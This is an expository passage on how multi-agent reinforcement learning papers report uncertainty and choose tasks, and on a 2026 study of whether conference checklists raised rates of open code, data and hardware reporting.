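In research on cooperating agents, Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no measure of uncertainty. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from April to December 2022. They state that 33.8% of the older papers and 31% of the newer ones report a measure of spread. These are probably the shares that don't, since the older figure comes from the same database Gorsane and colleagues used. Either way, the share barely changed, and a fifth of the newer papers didn't say how they combined their scores. Agarwal and colleagues' recommendations were still recent in 2022, so these counts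 may understate how many papers follow them now.

The choice of tasks was no more consistent. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) found that no scenario appeared in all the papers it examined, and some appeared in only one.

Agarwal and colleagues suggested that researchers have little incentive to report more carefully, because careful reporting usually leads to more modest claims. They hoped conferences would help by requiring it, and noted that the 2021 NeurIPS checklist for authors already included a question about error bars.

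The evidence on checklists is mixed. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, but the improvement began before the checklists. At NeurIPS, the share with open code rose by about 5 percentage points a year both before and after the conference introduced its checklist in 2019. The share that described the hardware rose by 0.8 points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 points a year after it. A checklist may therefore help most with details that few authors already report. The study didn't count error bars or check how authors chose their tasks.
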